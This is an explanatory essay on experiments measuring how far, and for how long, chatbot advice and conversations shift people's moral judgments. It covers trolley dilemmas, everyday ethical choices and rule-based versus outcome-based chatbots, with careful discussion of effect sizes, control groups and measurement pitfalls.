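# How much, and for how long, does AI change people's moral views?

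## What counts as a measured shift in moral attitudes, and why would its size matter?

Research on AI persuasion measures how far a conversation with an AI system changes what people think. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text to produce replies in ordinary language, and a chatbot is an LLM offered as a conversation partner. Since 2022, psychologists and political scientists have recorded people's views before and after they talk with chatbots about moral dilemmas, conspiracy theories and public policy. Some surveyed the same people again weeks or months later to see how much of the change remained. The results also matter for moral philosophy, because people often cite wide agreement as a reason to think that a moral change, such as the acceptance of same-sex relationships, was an improvement. If AI changes how widely people agree, it also affects the strength of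 that reason.

### Judgments, attitudes, policy views and factual beliefs

A moral judgment is a person's verdict on a particular act or case. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), students in Hong Kong rated one-sentence scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). A moral attitude, such as how wrong someone thinks assisted death is regardless of who the patient is, is more general and usually more stable. *About 6 in 10 Americans don't have moral objections to medical aid in dying* (Leppert, 2026) reports that 35% of US adults call the practice morally wrong, 34% call it acceptable and 29% do not regard it as a moral issue.

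A policy view concerns what the law or the government should do. *Most Americans Favor Legal Euthanasia* (Yi, 2024) reports that 66% of Americans think the law should let doctors help a patient die by suicide, but only 53% find the practice morally acceptable. Gallup, the pollster, asks whether it is morally acceptable "regardless of whether or not you think it should be legal". Some of the 13-point gap may come from wording, because the legal question describes a terminal patient in severe pain who asks for help, while the moral question only names the practice.

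A factual belief is a claim about how the world is, for instance that a government staged a terrorist attack on its own citizens. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines AI dialogues that weaken belief in such conspiracies. When participants changed their minds, they most often credited the chatbot's factual arguments.

A shift in one of these need not carry over to another, because people hold them for different reasons. Someone who opposes assisted death because she thinks all killing is wrong can come to believe that the legal safeguards work without changing her moral attitude. Moral and legal views can also differ. Pew Research Center's *Social and moral considerations on abortion* (2022) found that about half of Americans think the law should allow abortion in some cases where they consider it morally wrong. The two are still related, since it also found that 86% of those who want abortion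 illegal without exception say it is always morally wrong.

Experiments with chatbots have found similar gaps. Teng and colleagues also asked how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. Their chatbot shifted these ratings slightly during the session, and two weeks later they no longer differed from those in the control condition, although the immorality ratings were still far from where they had started. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had LLMs urge British adults to sign real petitions. In their second experiment, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. But supplying information about the issue, compared with the other strategies, had the largest effect on people's opinion of the petition and the smallest on signing. Across 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, there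 was no significant correlation between the effect on opinion and the effect on signing. With so few data points, the analysis could have missed a moderate correlation, but the results don't justify inferring one effect from the other.

Inferring people's general moral outlook from their judgments of single cases also requires care. Researchers who want to do this use tools such as process dissociation, which separately estimates how much weight people give to outcomes and to not doing harm.

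### The standard experiment

Most of the experiments share a design, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used with nearly 77,000 people in Britain in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants first rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to a conversation with an LLM instructed to persuade them or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Everyone then rated the statements again, and in one of the three experiments the researchers asked again a month later.

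Random assignment makes the chatbot group and the control group alike, on average, in everything except the conversation, so the day's news, boredom with the survey and second thoughts affect both equally. The effect is the chatbot group's average answer minus the control group's. Some researchers have the control group chat with a chatbot about something harmless (cats or dogs, in the Hong Kong study), which also removes any effect of simply talking to a chatbot.

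Random assignment lets researchers draw conclusions only about the effect of what they assigned. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), every participant talked to a persuasive LLM for at least three exchanges, and a randomly chosen group saw a warning beforehand. The study can therefore measure the effect of the warning, but not of the conversation, because it had no comparable group that skipped the conversation.

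### One data set, three measures

Suppose that 200 people rate the statement "It is morally acceptable for a doctor to help a dying patient end her life" from 0 (disagree completely) to 100 (agree completely). A coin toss sends half of them to a chatbot that argues for the statement and half to a chat about pets. These are the invented averages:

| | First answer | Right after | One month later |
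| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot group | 50 | 60 | 56 |
| Control group | 50 | 52 | 53 |
| Difference | 0 | 8 | 3 |

The immediate effect is 8 percentage points, because the chatbot group rose by 10 and the control group rose by 2 without any persuasion. A percentage point here is a point on the answer scale, but the term can also mean one person in a hundred. If the answers in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 20, about 54 of the 100 people in the control group end up above the midpoint, compared with 69 in the chatbot group. Counted this way, the same conversation produced a shift of 15 percentage points. An effect of 8 points in one study and 15 in another may therefore be the same result.

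Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the answers, which lets researchers compare results from a 9-point scale with results from a 100-point one. An 8-point difference with a standard deviation of 20 gives a d of 0.4. But d also depends on how much people disagreed to begin with. If the standard deviation were 10, the same 8-point difference would give a d of 0.8.

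A d that looks large can describe a shift that few people would notice in themselves. In the Hong Kong results, the average immorality rating fell from 7.49 to 7.10 when the chatbot argued for leniency. That is a drop of 0.39 points on a nine-point scale, but Teng and colleagues report a d of 0.735. The chatbot argued for leniency only where the first rating was above 5, so the first ratings in that group were close together, with a standard deviation of 0.76. Dividing the drop by that standard deviation gives only about 0.5, so Teng and colleagues must have used an even smaller divisor.

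The retained share is the effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect. Here it is 3 divided by 8, or 37.5%, close to the 36% to 42% that Hackenburg and colleagues found a month after conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both effects need to be measured against a control group. Without one, a researcher would see the chatbot group rise by 10 points and keep 6 of them, and would report a retained share of 60%.

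Retained shares are also imprecise. With 100 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on each difference is about 5.5 points either way. The immediate effect of 8 points is clearly above zero, but the follow-up effect of 3 may not be, and the true retained share could be anywhere from none to all of the immediate effect. Researchers can reduce the margin by adjusting for each person's first answer. If first and second answers correlate at 0.8, it shrinks to about 3.3 points.

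For that reason, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, recommend asking the question both before and after whenever possible. One concern is that people may stick to their first answer or guess what the researchers are testing. Clifford and colleagues found little sign of either, but *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that they relied on six experiments with convenience samples of fairly practised survey-takers.

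### How a shift can look larger than it is

Some studies have no neutral control group and instead compare people whom a chatbot pushed in opposite directions. In the invented experiment, a third group of 100 might talk to a chatbot that argues against assisted death and end with an average of 44. The gap between the two persuaded groups would then be 60 minus 44, or 16 points, although each conversation moved people only 8 points from the control group's average of 52. Comparing opposite advice is a good way to detect whether advice matters at all, because it makes the gap as wide as possible, but it roughly doubles the apparent effect of a single conversation. It can also hide a lopsided effect. If a control group would have ended at 58, the same 16 points would consist of a 2-point shift upward and a 14-point shift downward.

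A demand effect is a change in participants' answers that comes from guessing what the researchers want. If 20 of the 100 people in the chatbot group guess the hypothesis and each add 15 points to be helpful, the group average rises by 3 points, so only 5 of the 8 measured points come from persuasion.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how common this is. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 people and found that telling some of them the hypothesis in advance made no difference on average. Even paying participants for the "right" answer did not consistently produce the effect. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) found no effect in a moral dilemma either. But *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*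 pools 252 results from 52 studies and finds an average effect of 0.21 in the expected direction, on a measure almost the same as Cohen's d. In the invented data that would be about 4 points, half of the effect. However, those studies gave participants explicit cues about the expected result, which most researchers take care to avoid. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the field and conclude that good design normally deals with the problem.

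Participants may be more likely to guess the hypothesis in a chatbot experiment than in the average survey. Mummolo and Peterson argue that participants struggle to guess it when they see one version of a text among many other questions. It is much easier to guess when a chatbot argues one side for several minutes just before the original question is repeated. Researchers can partly check for this by asking participants afterwards what they thought the study was about. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), where an AI writing assistant suggested slanted sentences, most participants thought the topic was social media or the use of writing assistants. This result is more reassuring for studies of such subtle influence than for studies in which a chatbot argues openly.

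Regression to the mean can look like a change in views even when nothing has influenced people. Suppose 100 people have a settled view of 60, but each answers 50 or 70 with equal chance depending on the day. About 50 of them will answer 70 the first time. If those 50 are asked again, and nobody has spoken to them in between, about half will answer 70 and half 50, so their average will fall 10 points, from 70 to 60.

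The Hong Kong chatbot lowered high ratings and raised low ones, but regression to the mean would have the same effect. To check for this, Teng and colleagues looked at scenes that participants had rated but not discussed, and split them into high and low the same way. Those ratings did not change significantly during the session, so regression does not explain the immediate shift. Over the next two weeks, ratings of the undiscussed scenes that had started above 5 fell (p = 0.005, a drop that chance alone would produce about once in 200 tries), while ratings of the discussed scenes held steady. The researchers take this as proof that the persuasion lasted and was not due to regression. But the gap between discussed and undiscussed scenes narrowed in those two weeks, so part of the leniency they recorded at follow-up would probably have appeared without a chatbot.

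### Certifying moral progress

To call a moral change progress, we need a reason to think it is an improvement. A certifying judgment is a collective judgment, from a survey, a panel or a pool of raters, that people use as evidence that a change is an improvement. Some philosophers rely on such judgments too. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, notes that several authors avoid stating criteria for progress. They start with changes that they assume most people would agree were progress, then ask how these came about. Critics reply that this takes the status quo for granted.

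Philip Kitcher sets a more demanding standard for endorsement. According to Kellogg's (2022) review of his book *Moral Progress*, Kitcher considers a solution to a moral problem justified if an ideal conversation would endorse it. Such a conversation would represent everyone with a stake, admit only proposals consistent with the best information, and engage its participants with one another. A change is progressive if it would survive an endless series of such solutions. No poll comes close to meeting these conditions, so actual agreement can only roughly indicate what the ideal conversation would endorse. One of Kitcher's commentators objects that much moral progress has come about through power rather than conversation, in which case agreement may partly reflect which side won.

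Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue in *What Is Moral Progress?* that an improvement is progress in the fullest sense only if it involves better moral capacities or results from people using those capacities. On their account, how people came to a view matters as well as how many hold it. People still debate whether AI influence disqualifies a judgment.

Outside philosophy, the usual evidence of a shift in moral attitudes is a survey trend. Gallup found in 2026 that 49% of Americans consider abortion morally acceptable, down from 54% in 2024. Some people will see that five-point drop as moral decline and others as recovery, but both groups treat it as a sign of where morality is heading. A chatbot effect of that size would matter to them if it lasted until the next poll and mostly pushed people in one direction. If chatbots moved as many people towards acceptance as away from it, the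 net direction (the share pushed one way minus the share pushed the other) would be zero, and the 49% could stay the same even though many people had changed their minds.

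## How far does chatbot advice move a single moral judgment?

In December 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. As they reworded the question, its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it, apparently at random. *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023) reports that many people who then read one of these answers adopted its conclusion. Other researchers have since tested AI advice about everyday decisions, and the effect of AI advice on military cadets and people in their seventies. Some have also examined whether people follow the advice because of its reasons or simply because it recommends something.

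### Opposite advice on the trolley problem

Krügel and colleagues used two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone hits a switch to divert it to a track where it will kill one. In the bridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people would hit the switch but not push the stranger.

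The researchers recruited 1,851 US residents. Each read one of the dilemmas and a screenshot of one of ChatGPT's answers, which was attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unidentified "moral advisor". There were six answers, three on each side, and combining them with the two dilemmas and two sources made 24 conditions. Participants then gave their own judgment. Afterwards they had to say who had advised them and what the advice had been, and the researchers analysed only the 767 people (41%) who got both right.

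In the bridge dilemma, the majority view depended on which answer people read, whether it came from ChatGPT or the moral adviser. Among those who read ChatGPT's case for pushing the stranger, 63% thought it was the right thing to do, compared with 25% of those who read its case against. When the same words came from the moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%. These percentages are from a later paper by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025).

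The gap was smaller in the switch dilemma. For ChatGPT's advice, the researchers report a z statistic of 3.76, and values above about 2 rarely occur by chance. If the groups were about equal in size, this corresponds to a gap of roughly 25 to 30 percentage points.

Krügel and colleagues describe the effect as almost the same whether or not people knew the advice came from a chatbot. That description fits the switch results better than the bridge results, where the gap was 55 points with the human adviser and 38 with ChatGPT. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054), so it is unclear from this experiment whether people give less weight to a chatbot's advice in the harder bridge case.

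### What the 38 points measure

No group in this experiment judged the dilemmas without advice, so the 38 points are the gap between people who received opposite advice. If 44% of people given no advice would have approved of pushing the stranger, each kind of advice moved opinion by 19 points.

The Americans' true starting point was probably lower. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) gave the same dilemma to 130 people in Japan before showing them any AI text, and 27% called pushing appropriate. If the Americans had also started at 27%, ChatGPT's argument for pushing would have raised approval by 36 points, and its argument against would have lowered it by only 2. The two samples differ in country, age and answer scale, so this comparison only illustrates how lopsided the effect could have been.

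Excluding people who failed the two questions could have inflated the gap, because people who misremember a text often haven't read it properly, and a text can't persuade those who haven't read it. If everyone who failed had ignored the advice, the gap among all participants would have been about 16 points (41% of 38).

Because the questions came after the advice, the exclusions may also have made the groups less comparable. Suppose 100 people read advice to push the stranger, and 40 approve of pushing while 60 reject it. Some of those who reject it may later recall the advice as having agreed with them. If 10 of the 40 and 30 of the 60 fail the check, 30 people remain on each side, and approval appears to be 50% instead of 40%. Nobody knows whether this happened here, but 59% of the sample was excluded, which is enough to make such a distortion possible. A check before the advice, or an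 analysis that also included everyone who failed, would have avoided the problem.

Some participants must have been wrong about whether the advice influenced them. When asked whether they would have made the same judgment without it, 80% said yes. That share is plausible on its own, because a gap of 38 points consists of two shifts that average 19 points, so the advice might have changed only about one in five judgments. But if the people it moved had been the 20% who said no, replacing their judgments with the ones they said they would have made without advice would have closed the gap. Krügel and colleagues found that the judgments people said they would have made still differed by advice in every comparison. Participants were less confident about others, with only 67% thinking that other participants would have judged the same way without advice.

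### Selling a laptop to your uncle

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used dilemmas that someone might plausibly type into ChatGPT, rather than rare ones such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one of them, a person has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200 and then discovers that it would sell for $300 online.

Their first study had 189 participants in the UK, after excluding people who failed an attention check. Each participant read six such dilemmas, with four sentences of advice on each. The advice either always favoured the selfish option or always favoured the generous one. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all of it, but the researchers told some participants that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who "holds a PhD in philosophy". Participants then used a slider to show what they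 thought the person should do, from -50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the generous one).

On a 100-point scale, people who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than people who read generous advice. If both kinds of advice were equally effective, each moved answers by six or seven points. That is much less dramatic than a majority changing sides, though answers on a slider are hard to compare with answers to a yes-or-no question.

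The effect also varied across dilemmas. Among participants who believed that ChatGPT was advising them, the difference was significant in only three of the six. Landes and colleagues then chose two of those three, the laptop and a used car, for their next study. This makes sense for studying why advice works, which requires an effect to explain. But because the dilemmas were chosen this way, the effect sizes in that study are probably larger than they would be for the average everyday question.

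### Does it matter who gives the advice?

People say they trust chatbots less than humans on moral questions. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett studied how people perceive AI moral advisers in four experiments with 2,604 participants. Landes and colleagues cite this work as finding that people trust a human adviser more even when the advice is identical. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), by Claessens and colleagues, extends the research to 6,896 people in 12 countries. These participants also generally trusted human advisers more, particularly when the advice was utilitarian (favouring the best overall outcome). They still tended to adjust their own judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological (appealing to duties and prohibitions).

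The lower trust does not seem to reflect worse advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's replies to real questions from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column, with the columnist's own. The 187 raters, who included laypeople, business students and a panel of scholars and clergy, found the two sets of replies about equally useful. When they had to choose, 57% preferred GPT-4's.

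Several experiments have compared how far human and AI advisers move people, and most found no difference. In the laptop study, participants rated the philosopher's advice as more reliable than ChatGPT's (58 against 51 out of 100), but it did not move them detectably further. Wolff reports no meaningful difference in any of four studies in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 US military cadets spent three months working on simulated missions with either a human assistant or a talking robot head, then received moral advice from their assistant. About half of each group changed their answer (20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human).

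These comparisons are imprecise. With so few cadets, the margin of error on the difference between robot and human is about 26 percentage points either way. In the laptop study it is about 11 points on the slider, almost as large as the effect of the advice itself. The only sizeable gap in these results, 17 points in the bridge dilemma, favoured the human. Together, the studies make a large human advantage unlikely, but a chatbot could still be somewhat less persuasive than a person, since most of the studies could not reliably detect a difference of that size.

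Landes and colleagues got a clearer answer when they varied how useful the adviser's earlier advice had been, instead of the adviser's identity. In their second study, 490 people first answered one of the two dilemmas and then helped to test a chatbot called AdviceAI. They asked it two questions of their own and read its advice on another dilemma. The researchers had instructed it to be useful to some participants and to sound helpful but be useless to the others. In the useless version, it told one participant who asked about lazy teammates that the remedy might include daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. AdviceAI then appeared to advise on the original dilemma, using the text from the first study, and participants answered again.

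The ratings show that people noticed. On a scale from -50 to 50, they gave the useful version 38 and the useless one -33. Yet its record made no significant difference to how far they followed its advice. The coefficients of the researchers' statistical model give these average changes, with positive numbers meaning a move towards generosity:

| AdviceAI's record | After selfish advice | After generous advice |
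| --- | --- | --- |
| Useful | -17.6 | +6.2 |
| Useless | -17.6 | +11.5 |

The gap between selfish and generous advice was slightly narrower in the top row, whereas it would have been wider if people had deferred to a trusted source. Given the margin of error, a good record could have added at most about 5 points to a gap of more than 20.

The table also shows that selfish advice moved people further, possibly because most people start on the generous side. In the third study, first answers averaged 25 on a scale from -50 to 50, which left 75 points of room to move in the selfish direction and only 25 in the generous one. The larger movement therefore doesn't show that the selfish advice was more convincing.

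Landes and colleagues also report an average change of 18.5 points across all conditions. This average counts movement in either direction, so it would be above zero even if the advice had no effect and people just answered a little differently the second time. The changes in the table are a better measure of the advice's effect, but no group answered twice without advice, so some of the movement may come from rereading the dilemma.

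### Following the reasons or following the recommendation

Two groups of researchers found that advice still influenced people's moral judgments when it came without reasons. They were testing whether people respond to the reasons they are given, which would be the obvious explanation if neither the adviser's identity nor its record matters much.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl ran a second, larger experiment with 1,269 people, later published as *Justification optional*. Participants judged a dilemma about sacrificing one life for five after reading advice that either included a short argument or only stated a conclusion. They accepted the advice equally readily with or without the argument. The same was true when the advice came from a human moral adviser, so this isn't specific to chatbots. The researchers suggest that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma, and that chatbots make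 advice available on almost any question.

In their third study, Landes and colleagues added absurd reasons. All 663 participants first used the helpful version of AdviceAI and then received its recommendation to take the selfish option. One group read the original reasons for it. Another read a neutral summary of the dilemma instead, of about the same length. The third group read the absurd reasons, which were that laptops can become sentient, that aliens monitor online sales and that fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price.

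People given absurd reasons moved about 7 points towards generosity, against the chatbot's advice. In the other two groups, the average answer fell from 25.3 to 16.9, with no significant difference between good reasons and none. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the chatbot, adopting its recommendation unless something in the reply looks obviously wrong. They call this a "seems good enough" rule. It would also explain why a useless record did not reduce the chatbot's influence in the second study, since people apparently checked only the reply in front of them.

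The evidence for deference is good but not decisive. The group given no reasons moved by about 7 points. The two groups together moved by 8.4, so the group given good reasons must have moved by about 10. With about 220 people in each group, the margin of error on that 3-point difference is about 4 points, so the results are compatible with reasons adding nothing or doubling the effect.

People may also supply the reasons themselves. A bare recommendation to sell online could make participants think again about getting $300 instead of $200, even though the text never mentioned that reason. However, participants who read the good reasons were more likely to say that the advice had raised points they hadn't considered. If new considerations moved people, that group should have moved clearly further.

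A control group that reread the dilemma without a recommendation would have helped here. If its answers had also fallen by several points, the case for deference would be much weaker. This objection applies less to the trolley experiments, because they compared recommendations on opposite sides. Rereading alone can't explain why people given opposite recommendations ended up on different sides. The agreement between the two sets of experiments is the best reason to think that a recommendation has some effect of its own.

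People's accounts of their own reasoning are a limited guide to how the advice affected them. In the laptop studies, participants mostly denied that the chatbot had affected their answer. Those who read good reasons reported more rethinking than those who read none, but did not move significantly further. Among the cadets, explanations that openly deferred to the advice never exceeded 8% of responses, which the researchers take as a sign that the cadets were not simply obeying. But the explanations changed with the advice. After a recommendation to minimise total deaths, 49% of cadets appealed to the number of lives and 33% to protecting civilians. After the opposite recommendation, the figures were 22% and 57%. The advice may have drawn their attention to different considerations, or they may have accepted it first and found a justification afterwards, and their written answers would look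 much the same either way.

Uncertainty about a dilemma seems to matter more than trust in AI. Tamura and colleagues found that people who considered a dilemma difficult were more likely to change sides after reading an AI counterargument. In the switch dilemma, people with less confidence in their first answer were also more likely to change sides. Neither general trust in AI nor previous use of an LLM predicted who would. This fits the idea that people use advice to get out of a hard choice. Wolff found that people were more likely to revise a decision when they considered the advice helpful. The reasons in the advice may have persuaded them, but people may also rate advice as more helpful because they have just taken it.

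If a bare recommendation causes most of the shift, then a chatbot that argues better need not move people much further on questions like these. Which side it recommends would matter more. The ChatGPT of December 2022 recommended one side or the other more or less at random, so across many users its advice would have pushed people in both directions. A chatbot that always gave the same answer would push them all the same way, even if its arguments were no better and people trusted it no more.

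### How easily people change sides again

Many of these judgments changed after a few minutes of reading, which suggests people did not hold them very firmly. Tamura and colleagues tested this most directly, by always showing participants an argument against their own answer. The participants were 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83. Each person judged both trolley dilemmas on a scale from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). An experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing a case for the other side. Participants read the case aloud and judged again.

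In the switch dilemma 32% of participants changed sides, and in the bridge dilemma 37% did, but the difference was not significant. The researchers had expected fewer people to change sides in the bridge dilemma, since pushing someone to his death provokes a stronger emotional reaction.

Some of these people would probably have changed sides without hearing a counterargument, since moving from 4 to 3 counts as a reversal. No group answered twice without one, so we can't tell how many. The setting also added pressure, because the experimenter explained only at the end that the dilemmas have no correct answer and that the AI had not found anyone's judgment to be mistaken. Wolff's fourth study provides some evidence that the advice itself has an effect. Participants there also decided before and after receiving advice, and their decisions were substantially less stable when the advice opposed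 their first choice.

Older participants reversed their judgments more often than the students did (39% versus 23% in the switch dilemma and 41% versus 32% in the bridge dilemma), but the difference across both dilemmas was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). They did move significantly further along the scale in the switch dilemma. Among the older group, those who changed sides in the bridge dilemma scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests. Tamura and colleagues suggest that people may rely on the chatbot to save mental effort. Another possible explanation is unfamiliarity with LLMs, since only 9 of the 74 older participants had ever used one, compared with 47 of the 56 students.

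A high rate of reversal is also a poor guide to where a group's opinion ends up. Before the counterarguments, 84 of the 130 participants approved of hitting the switch and 46 did not. Suppose that about a third of each side changed their minds, with 27 people moving to disapproval and 15 to approval. Although 42 people would have reversed their judgment, the number who approved would have fallen by only 12, from 65% of the group to 55%.

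The cadets could sacrifice all the soldiers to save all the civilians, do the reverse, or choose one of three compromises. After they gave a first answer, their assistant recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, even at the expense of civilians, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The same assistant then recommended keeping civilian deaths as low as possible, and 28 of those 30 changed again, 16 of them back to their first answer.

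The researchers describe the other 14 as having adopted a lasting change, which seems inconsistent with their own figures. The cadets gave all three answers in a single session, and only one of the 62 was more willing to sacrifice civilians at the end than at the beginning. Nearly all of the 14 must therefore have ended up less willing than they began, which is the direction the second recommendation favored. As far as the results show, the first recommendation had almost no remaining effect once the cadets had heard the second.

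Most cadets leaned towards protecting civilians before they received any advice, and the recommendation to do so always came second. They may therefore have welcomed it as permission to return to their own view, rather than believing whatever they heard last. Giving half of the cadets the recommendations in the opposite order would have separated the two explanations. Either way, an opposing recommendation undid the shift within the same session, even after three months of working with the assistant.

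The fact that contrary advice can reverse a judgment doesn't show how long the judgment would last without it. A person who never hears the other side might keep the new judgment for years or forget it by the next morning. None of the trolley experiments, the laptop studies, the Japanese study or the cadet study measured participants' judgments again on a later day. Landes and colleagues predict that their effects will be fairly short-lived, on the theory that opinions last less well when they rest on a cue, such as a recommendation, than when they rest on an argument the person has thought through. Teng and colleagues did find changed ratings two weeks later, but their participants had discussed the scenes with a chatbot, so the result can't show how long people keep a judgment they adopted from a few lines of advice.

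## Do longer conversations change people's moral outlook for weeks?

A few lines of advice can flip a person's judgment about one dilemma, and contrary advice can flip it back. Someone whose moral outlook had changed would give more weight to rules, or to consequences, even in cases she had never discussed. Two studies from 2026 come closest to testing for such a change. In both, people discussed each case with a chatbot instead of just reading its recommendation, and answered the same questions again two weeks later.

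Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had people discuss 20 dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that followed either a rule-based or an outcome-based morality. Participants' views shifted towards the chatbot's morality and the shift mostly lasted, which the researchers interpret as "deep internalization rather than superficial agreement". Teng and colleagues report that the effect of five-minute conversations about everyday wrongs grew over the following two weeks. Both claims depend heavily on how the researchers turned answers into scores.

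### Separating rules from outcomes

Someone may refuse to push the stranger off the bridge because she believes killing is wrong whatever the consequences, or just because she doesn't care much about saving more lives. We can't tell which from her answer alone. *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) uses process dissociation to separate the two, by asking people about two versions of each dilemma.

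In the incongruent version, rules and outcomes conflict. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* gives the example of townspeople hiding from murderous soldiers when a baby is about to cry. Smothering the baby would save everyone else. In the congruent version, the soldiers would only force the townspeople to do hard labour. Killing the baby would then do more harm than it would prevent, so a concern for outcomes and a rule against killing both favour refusing.

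The method assumes that outcomes settle the matter for a person on some share of occasions, U. On the other occasions she follows the rule against harm with probability D, and otherwise accepts the harm. In a congruent dilemma she refuses if either outcomes or the rule decide. In an incongruent one she refuses only if outcomes don't decide and the rule does:

P(reject, congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

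P(reject, incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves U, and dividing the second line by 1 − U leaves D:

U = P(reject, congruent) − P(reject, incongruent)

D = P(reject, incongruent) / (1 − U)

Suppose someone rejects the harm in 90% of congruent dilemmas and 50% of incongruent ones. Her U, or outcome score, is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. Her D, or rule score, is 0.50 / (1 − 0.40) = 0.83. Another person who rejects 60% and 20% has the same outcome score, but his rule score is 0.20 / (1 − 0.40) = 0.33.

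Some evidence suggests that the two scores measure different things. Conway and Gawronski found that giving people a distracting mental task lowered only the outcome score, while encouraging empathy raised only the rule score. The scores were only weakly correlated in the three experiments of *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, which included 449 people in total.

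Individual scores are coarse, though, because they usually come from ten dilemmas of each kind. If the woman in the example rejected the harm in one more congruent dilemma, her outcome score would go from 0.40 to 0.50 and her rule score from 0.83 to 1. A high rule score can also come from a general tendency to say no rather than from following a rule, since anyone who rejects the harm in every dilemma gets an outcome score of 0 and a rule score of 1.

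### Twenty dilemmas with a principled chatbot

In their first study, Lyu and colleagues recruited 160 people online and analysed the 124 who completed all three sessions with usable data. Participants first judged the 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they each discussed every dilemma with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random, before judging again. Two weeks after that, they judged the same dilemmas alone again. The conversations totalled 6,106 exchanges, on average about 49 per person and between two and three per dilemma. Each participant's exchanges all took place in one session, so the study tests a long conversation rather than repeated ones.

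These are the average scores:

| | Before | With the chatbot | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule score, rule-based chatbot | -0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule score, outcome-based chatbot | -0.25 | -0.30 | -0.15 |
| Outcome score, rule-based chatbot | -0.18 | -0.34 | -0.33 |
| Outcome score, outcome-based chatbot | -0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The researchers must have standardised the scores, so that 1 stands for one standard deviation, because each type of score averages about zero over the three sessions and a raw rule score can't be negative. Each chatbot raised the score that matched its morality and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by a d of 0.90 on the rule score and 0.98 on the outcome score. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, or 59% and 74% of their original size. The gap in rule scores had shrunk by about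 two-fifths, although Lyu and colleagues describe the overall change as "only slight decay".

This effect amounts to roughly two to four changed answers out of 20, if Lyu's participants varied about as much as people in a different sample. *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found* reports standard deviations in that sample of 0.27 for the raw rule score and 0.28 for the raw outcome score. With similar variation, each chatbot would have raised the corresponding score by a little over 0.2.

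Everyone in this study talked to a chatbot, so the gaps of 0.90 and 0.98 compare people who got opposite advice. Because people were randomly assigned, the gaps are still good evidence that the choice of chatbot made a difference, even two weeks later. But they don't show how much each chatbot contributed, or how much scores change on their own when people judge the same dilemmas three times.

The second study, with 274 Americans, included a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with that group, people who talked to the rule-based chatbot had higher rule scores (d = 0.77), and people who talked to the outcome-based one had higher outcome scores (d = 0.67). So the immediate effects don't come only from comparing the two chatbots with each other. However, the rule-based chatbot also lowered outcome scores by 0.75, whereas in the first study it had hardly moved them, so its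 influence may be less selective than it first appeared. The researchers did not follow up with these participants, so all the evidence that the effects last comes from the first study, which had no control group.

### A changed outlook or remembered answers?

The follow-up used only dilemmas that participants had already discussed, so it couldn't distinguish a change in general moral outlook from memory. Suppose a participant decides, after talking to the outcome-based chatbot, that smothering the baby is appropriate, and gives the same answer two weeks later. She may now care more about outcomes in general, or she may remember the chatbot's argument about that baby or her own last answer.

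Lyu and colleagues chose a two-week gap because earlier persuasion researchers had considered it long enough to limit the role of memory. I am less confident that it is long enough for dilemmas like these, since participants had already judged each one twice and discussed it in between.

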